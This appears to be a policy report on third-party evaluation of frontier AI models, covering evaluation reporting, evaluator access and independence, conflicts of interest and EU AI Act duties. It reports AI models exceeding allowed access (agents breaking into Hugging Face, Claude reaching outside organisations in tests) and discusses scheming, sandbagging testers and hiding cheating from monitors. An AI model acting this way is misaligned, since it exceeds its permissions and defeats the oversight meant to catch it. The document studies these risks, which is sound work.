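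One review checked whether the record for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the settings checked were only the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent tests, they also included the testing software, the agent's plan and the limits on its work. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

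The median benchmark's record also contained only 10.7% of the information the team wanted, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. This figure may understate what benchmark creators published, because the team took descriptions from an existing set of documentation cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card. Some missing settings could also have been published elsewhere, for example if a developer gave the temperature in a footnote and the leaderboard left it out. Readers who rely on the leaderboard would still lack the information, but the developer may not be at fault.

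Only 1.8% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences are probably random, but nobody can tell which without the evaluation settings.

The project's live website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now has a larger collection, in which 78% of results have at least one undisclosed setting. The lower figure doesn't show an improvement on 96.5%, because the website uses a different list of settings. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists those settings, which include the reasoning budget, the number of attempts and the version of the testing software. It also explains that the site leaves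 missing scores blank instead of estimating them, so that readers can see the gaps.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on reporting and proposes a short summary of one model's results, with space for languages, capability scores, safety scores and outside risk assessments. Its sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, has no entries for safety tests or outside assessments, and no scoring rule for 6 of its 11 capability benchmarks. The paper also recommends that developers publish a procedure for challenging their claims, with deadlines for a response.

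Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the conditions of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the cards cover limits on computing and data access, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. An Audit Card would help a reader decide how far to trust the evaluator, while an EvalCard would suit someone choosing a model. Neither gives as much detail about a single dangerous-capability test as STREAM requires.

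### Withholding dangerous details

A complete report on whether an AI model can help with chemical or biological weapons could itself help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues so accept that developers should leave out instructions for acquiring these weapons, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. They also allow developers to omit methods for getting around a model's safeguards if the developers have shared those methods with at least one outside body, such as a government AI safety institute.

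Developers can often publish an example question with the dangerous details removed. STREAM's sample entry for an example question blacks out the pathogen and the key steps, but readers can still see what kind of answer the question requires, how long the removed steps were and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. Some developers also keep questions secret to stop them from leaking into training data, but publishing one question out of 200 carries little risk of that.

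If a detail has to stay secret, a third party can attest to it instead. The developer says what it left out, shows that material to an independent body, and prints the body's statement in the report. STREAM then gives the same credit as for publication. The value of the statement depends on what it covers. "An outside institute reviewed our testing" adds very little. A statement that the institute read all 200 questions and the full prompts, and found that the elicitation followed good practice, gives readers information they could not get from the rest of the report.

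McCaslin and colleagues also don't want to force developers to reveal proprietary methods, and Reed and colleagues suggest attestation by an outside body for commercially valuable details of elicitation. Letting companies withhold such details makes the standard easier for them to adopt, but gives them a respectable reason to hide something embarrassing. Attestation limits this problem if the outside body has enough time and access to find faults and is free to report them.

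The risk of helping attackers explains only some of the gaps in published reports. An attacker learns nothing useful from a margin of error, the number of experts in a baseline or the time those experts had. The Gemini report also left out human scores that other researchers had already published.

### When the report and the test differ in quality

A careful test can be poorly reported. Developers write model reports under commercial deadlines, and STREAM counts only what appears in the report itself, even if the benchmark's creators published the same detail elsewhere. The rule is reasonable because readers shouldn't have to search through several papers, but it makes a low score weak evidence of bad work. It was also hard to separate poor methods from poor documentation in the review of 115 human baselines.

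Flaws in an evaluation can be hard to detect from its report. A benchmark paper can describe its scoring code accurately even if nobody has noticed that the code passes an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues confirmed such faults by running experiments. Reviewers also can't see tests that a developer ran but didn't mention. A report on only the best of six versions of a model, for example, could be complete in every other respect. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some companies have tried several versions of a model on a general benchmark to get a better score, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores.

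None of these reviews tests whether evaluations with better reports are themselves better. Researchers could find out by rerunning a random sample of tests from high-scoring and low-scoring reports and comparing how often the original conclusions hold in each group. They could do this now for public benchmarks and open-weight models. For a developer's private tests, they would need the questions, the logs and the model version tested, which only the developer can provide.

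## Case studies of outside evaluators: access and independence

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators some of this private material, on terms the two sides negotiate. Those terms determine the evaluator's access (what it can see and do) and its independence (how much it controls its own conclusions and what it publishes).

An evaluator can have access without independence, or the reverse. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 test of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran with no company involvement. The developers couldn't influence the findings, but they gave METR no training records or answers from staff. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that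 METR had found most informative.

### What each level of access allows

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to check the developer's claim that its model got 80% on the 200 laboratory questions and needs only ordinary safeguards. Each kind of access would let the evaluator answer some questions about this claim but not others.

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
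| Queries to the released product | Whether the product answers similar questions | Whether a low score comes from the model or from its safeguards |
| Queries to a version that doesn't refuse, with its written reasoning | What the model does when it cooperates, and whether it mentions being tested | What further training would bring out |
| The model's parameters | The effect of fine-tuning, or of altering the model's internal state | How the model came to behave as it does |
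| Training records | Whether the questions were in the training data, and whether training rewarded cheating | Why the developer made the choices it did |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | How often the developer ran the test and what it left out of the report | Anything the developer withheld |

An evaluator can have some of these kinds of access without others. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but usually without seeing its training records. A reviewer may read a company's confidential documents without ever running the model.

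In April 2025, METR evaluated o3 in partnership with its developer, OpenAI, and stated the limits of its work. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's actual ability or only a lower bound on it.

Less than a year later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to assess the risk from agents that the companies use themselves. Tests of released products can miss that risk because a company's staff may be using a stronger model.

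Apollo Research argues that even thorough tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which an outsider examines intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. For example, a model might cheat openly halfway through training, and the developer might penalise whatever cheating it can detect. The finished model may then be honest, or it may cheat only where it won't be detected. Tests of the finished model could easily give the same result in both cases, but the training records would at least give evaluators a reason to check for hidden cheating.

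Staff and documents can reveal things that no test would, such as a result the company decided not to publish. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews. This kind of evidence depends heavily on the company's honesty, because an evaluator can rerun a test that looks wrong but can't check an interview the same way.

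### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its reviews show how an evaluator can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked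 the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that risk is very low" would have thought that Anthropic's survey was what convinced METR.

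Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argued that misaligned models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. Its eight supporting claims included that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

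They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If a model is safe because it can't do serious damage, its safety is no evidence that a more capable successor will be safe, though good evidence about safeguards might also apply to the successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This matters because a clean result tells a reader almost nothing if the methods usually miss dangerous models. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the developer's methods never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 1% if the methods miss one dangerous model in ten, but only to about 8% if they miss eight in ten.

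METR's review was lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But that version included examples Anthropic had left out of the public one, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers had little formal independence. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it. It did neither, and METR says no conclusions changed before publication, only minor wording and some details of method. That is good evidence about this review, but if a company holds a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews unless the evaluator has a right to tell them.

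METR's third case involved the most access and the heaviest redactions. Anthropic's August report also covered the risk from AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

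Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public with what METR could read. Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but readers needed the private figures to see how close the estimate was to two.

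METR's companion assessment could state its main conclusions freely. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The public can't check how they reached that judgement because some of the evidence is redacted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Redaction harms readers most in a case like this, because they get one team's interpretation and can't form their own. They lose little when a redacted figure has only one sensible reading and an honest evaluator reports it.

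METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such disclosures let readers compare how redactions affected METR's reports. For its report on four companies earlier in the year, METR stated that, unless it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) went further, reading the passages withheld from the public and judging the redactions against four criteria.

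### The terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same article quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face,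 cautioning that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce is a non-profit research lab whose task is to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

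| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people from METR | People whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and some safety documents |
| Veto | None | None over the report, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
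| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

The most important difference is in the row on vetoes. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. If the internal model deceived its users ten times as often as the released model, the public wouldn't learn this from Transluce, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it receives the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee.

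OpenAI provides Transluce with computing, equipment and desks but does not otherwise pay it. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this is a sensible protection for an evaluator with limited access, because readers can then treat a refusal as part of the evidence.

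Anthropic's terms look better on paper, but "narrow" needs qualification. In the assessment that METR published three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted extensively. A promise not to veto a report protects its conclusion but doesn't determine how much of the reasoning is published.

Many safety researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's programme, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the programme as a voluntary step, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The pilot may be a first stage, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader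 assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

### What a narrower scope costs

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. The plan starts from a specific worry, that models might subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors, and divides it into four questions:

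- Does training give the model an incentive to subvert these methods?
- Can tests bring out such behaviour?
- Does it happen when OpenAI's staff use the model?
- Would reasoning about subversion be detectable?

Each question needs its own evidence. The evaluator has to see training tasks and rewards for the first, run experiments for the second and read logs of internal use for the third. For the fourth, it has to find out whether a model that was planning something would reveal it in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators reporting on any outside test state the claim it was designed to support.

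An evaluation designed around claims makes it easy to see what a restriction prevents evaluators from establishing, and a dispute soon provided an example. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo is concerned it may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

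Nobody outside the two organisations can yet say whose account of the agreement is right. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could answer only the first question, and only for a fraction of one model's training. If that training had ten stages and one of them rewarded concealment, an evaluator who saw a single stage, chosen at random, would miss the problem nine times out of ten. OpenAI would presumably choose the stage itself, so finding no problem there would be even weaker evidence that the other stages had none.

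The public knows about the dispute because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Without it, Apollo might have had to either publish a report that looked more complete than it was or publish nothing.

### Conditions that evaluators want

In September 2026, between the two companies' pledges and their agreements, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and also people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do this kind of work and have an interest in its terms. The letter asks for five things:

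1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the developer's board.
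4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

On redaction, the letter accepts only a time-limited process to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's pilot meets several of the letter's conditions, including the ones on payment and on contact with the board. It fails the fifth, because OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models are both broader than the letter allows. Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to meeting the conditions on access. Anthropic's reason for the heavy redactions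 in METR's assessment was to avoid helping other developers move faster. That could count as protecting intellectual property, so the letter wouldn't clearly have prevented the redactions.

The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as one example of how to write such conditions down. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it, and Transluce plans to record the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in this form. AEF-1 serves much the same purpose as *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025).

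*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to private information. Auditors would also judge a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It proposes AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal.

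The levels are useful because "independently audited" can otherwise describe very different kinds of audit. An auditor who reads documents selected by the company can find errors in them, as METR did with the miscounted survey answer, but needs other methods, such as randomly sampling complete logs, to detect documents the company has hidden. No public arrangement seems close to AAL-4 at present, and an evaluator who needs the company's approval for each access request falls some way short of it.

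Ajeya Cotra doubts that verification is the right first step. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity rather than for her employer, METR, she argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the evaluators' reasoning for themselves.

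Publication would also expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator gives only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful team from a lenient one, and a company can safely hire the lenient one. Cotra admits that full openness isn't practical. For its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which appeared six weeks after her essay, was much further from her ideal because it gave readers the verdict without most of the evidence.

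Verification and open investigation seem to suit different claims. An auditor can privately verify a claim such as "we monitor every training run" and report yes or no, and readers lose little by not seeing the evidence. A claim such as "the risk of misalignment is low" depends on contested judgements, so a private yes from one team gives readers much less reason to accept it.

### Conflicts of interest

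Joe Bak-Coleman thinks conditions like these give evaluators an appearance of independence they haven't earned. In a first post, he argued that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the members and the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the roughly 19-page AEF-1 itself and finds gaps that are closed by ordinary policies in medicine and science.

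Bak-Coleman's clearest example concerns jobs. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points out that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and that the answer on the checklist was still "No". He also cites a former OpenAI employee who worked on METR's report covering OpenAI and three other companies.

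Another gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, though it does bar the developer under test from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

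None of these examples shows that a conflict changed a finding, but Bak-Coleman doesn't need to show that, because a disclosure rule is meant to let readers allow for a possible bias they can't measure. Other safeguards already cover part of the problem. His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR told readers about them even though the checklist didn't require it. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But each organisation sets its own rules, and a shared standard is supposed to make them uniform. It would be easy to add a look-back period and a question about job offers to AEF-1.

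The conflict over future access is much harder to remove. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation has a reason to avoid conclusions that might keep it from being invited again. Transluce's plans for 2027 put it in this position, whether or not OpenAI ever takes advantage of it. METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence against the simplest worry, that a developer will cut off any evaluator that criticizes it. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and had wider access by October. But that is one case, and a company might more readily tolerate a critic who agrees that risk is low than one who says it is high.

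Evaluators that refuse fees from developers avoid an obvious conflict of interest, but they still need money, and relying on donations may create a less visible conflict. Bak-Coleman objects that under AEF-1 an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The letter's call for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding addresses both conflicts, but it doesn't specify who would provide the money. Agreements that guarantee several years of access and funding, and that the developer can't end early, would reduce the pressure on evaluators more than any disclosure form.

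### The case for internal testing and confidentiality

Developers generally treat outside assessment as an addition to their own testing. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that, in appropriate contexts, third-party assessments "may help" to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement a company's expertise. Under this wording, the company decides which contexts are appropriate.

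Developers have good practical reasons to do much of the testing themselves. Their staff can test a model every week during training, know what changed and why, and can fix a fault the same day. An outside team that arrives three weeks before release has to learn the model, build its tests and write a report in that time. If outside evaluation replaced internal testing, developers would find many problems later than they do now.

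That argument is about who should run the tests, and it gives no reason to keep the results from outsiders. The argument for secrecy is separate, and is largely the same as the argument for leaving dangerous or proprietary details out of model reports. Anthropic wants evaluators to see such material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Evaluators largely accept that such details can be withheld from the public. Apollo Research restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redactions for security and intellectual property.

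The disagreement is about who decides what is sensitive, and for how long. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason to withhold evidence on how to speed up AI research, even from the public's point of view, since a faster race might raise the risk that METR was assessing. But it is a poor reason to withhold evidence about gaps in monitoring or failures of alignment training. Cotra points out that developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing it privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. If one company keeps a monitoring failure secret, others may repeat it.

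### Whether developers act on findings

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes, but METR can only publish its findings. The effect of an outside evaluation therefore depends partly on whether the developer responds.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such responses in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They judged that 179 of these met preset criteria for a significant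 risk.

They found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings for which the study recorded no response. The study counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. If an evaluator privately told a developer about a way around its safeguards, and the developer blocked it within a week without announcing anything, the study would record no response. The same would happen if the developer announced "improved safeguards" without mentioning the evaluator. Companies sometimes have good reason for silence, since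 a detailed announcement can point attackers to a weakness in older versions.

Action is documented for 14% of the significant findings, so on this evidence alone, the share that led to action could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify.

That finding is still serious because outsiders have no better information, so they couldn't tell a developer that fixed everything from one that fixed nothing. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal steps for response, repair, verification and follow-up.

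Evaluators can get some evidence of whether a developer acted on their report by repeating a test on the next version of the model. If an attack worked in 60 of 100 attempts before the report and in 5 of 100 afterwards, something has probably changed, although the developer might have found the fault independently. The developer could settle that question with little effort by replying in writing to each serious finding. It could say whether it accepted the finding, what it had changed and, if the details were too dangerous to publish, which outside body had checked the repair.

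## Rules and standards: which criteria regulators and developers have adopted

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can make developers act on evaluation findings, whereas METR and Apollo Research can publish their findings but not enforce them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, test its models and fine it. Its AI Office does this work for general-purpose AI models. The main American and international documents on evaluating models are guidance, pledges or drafts, which a company can ignore without breaking the law.

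### The AI Act's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the Act applies to any company that puts a GPAI model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming) to find systemic risks.

The article gives very little detail for a duty backed by large fines. It doesn't specify how many questions a test needs, how hard the developer should try to draw out dangerous abilities, or whether anyone outside the company should take part. It also refers to "standardised protocols" that barely existed when the EU passed the law in June 2024.

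Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It can also fine a company for refusing it access to a model for an evaluation or for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. For example, if the AI Office asked a developer for all six runs of a test and received only the best one, the developer could be fined even if the testing was sound.

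The duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### What Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted a code to help developers meet these duties, and its safety chapter supplies much of what Article 55 leaves out (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that signs can use the Code to show the AI Office how it complies with the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its most convenient evidence of compliance,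 but any fine would be for breaking the Act.

Appendix 3 of the chapter covers evaluations. Its first criterion is "high scientific and technical rigour", which should ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The appendix doesn't name construct validity, which the 2024 paper placed under external validity. An official who thought that the 200 laboratory questions measured exam technique would therefore probably have to object under external validity.

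For elicitation, the Code requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk that tests bring out too little of the model's ability and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. It mentions fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, tools and extra computation. At a minimum, developers have to match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They also have to match the way people are likely to use the model, including any tools it will have.

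For a scenario about novices with $15,000, the attackers' level is easy to reach, but the developer must also use state-of-the-art techniques. For a scenario about a hostile state, the attackers' level may be the harder requirement to meet, because the developer has to guess what the state's experts can do.

If the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the developer has to test those safeguards under attack. Testers need suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that would make a score too low. They should have access, as appropriate, to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards.

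As an example of how much time evaluators need, the appendix states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". That is far more than the few days or hours that some developers' staff have had to consider results before a release. An official could use this figure to question why a team had only three days, without first settling what rigour means.

These requirements apply to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before release and after major changes. During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated benchmarks, which don't have to meet Appendix 3. The Code also requires signatories to define levels of risk in a written framework and log how and why they change it. The log works much like the disclosed changes to a registered plan, since the AI Office can see whether a developer moved a threshold after an unfavorable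 result.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Unless one of two exemptions applies, signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk and give them the same access, time and resources as an internal team. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' consent.

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or differ in any known way that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight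 benchmark, apart from differences "within a negligible margin of error".

The condition about benchmarks is hard to apply. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable one on five independent benchmarks. The new model has about an even chance of scoring higher on each, so it has only about a 3% chance (1/2⁵) of not scoring higher on any of them. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude nearly every model that deserved the exemption. If the developer accepts any gap that could be due to chance, models that are clearly better can qualify when the test is small. In the earlier comparison on 200 questions, the margin of error was about ±5 points. Reducing it to ±1 point would take about 4,500 questions (0.118 × 1.96²/0.01²). The Code instructs developers to allow for such errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but doesn't specify how wide.

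The rule deals well with gradual change. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment itself, so a developer can't keep exempting new models by comparing each with the one before until the newest is far more capable than any it has tested properly. The rule is weaker for older models, which can serve as references without that assessment. The reports for three of the best-documented models from spring 2025 left out important details about their biological tests.

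The other exemption applies when signatories "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

Some exemption of this kind is needed while skilled evaluators are scarce, because otherwise a company might not be able to release a safe model for reasons outside its control. But the exemption gives developers a reason to offer poor terms. If a company demanded a veto over publication and every good evaluator declined, the company might claim it had searched and found nobody. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms the company offered.

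The Code's tests of whether an evaluator is "adequately qualified" cover expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information, but not conflicts of interest. The AI Office has started to address this with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, which it discussed with 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It presents the proposal as the Office's current view, which may change as the field develops.

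### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI developers. Developers of models that pose systemic risk were also asked about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

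The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

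In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

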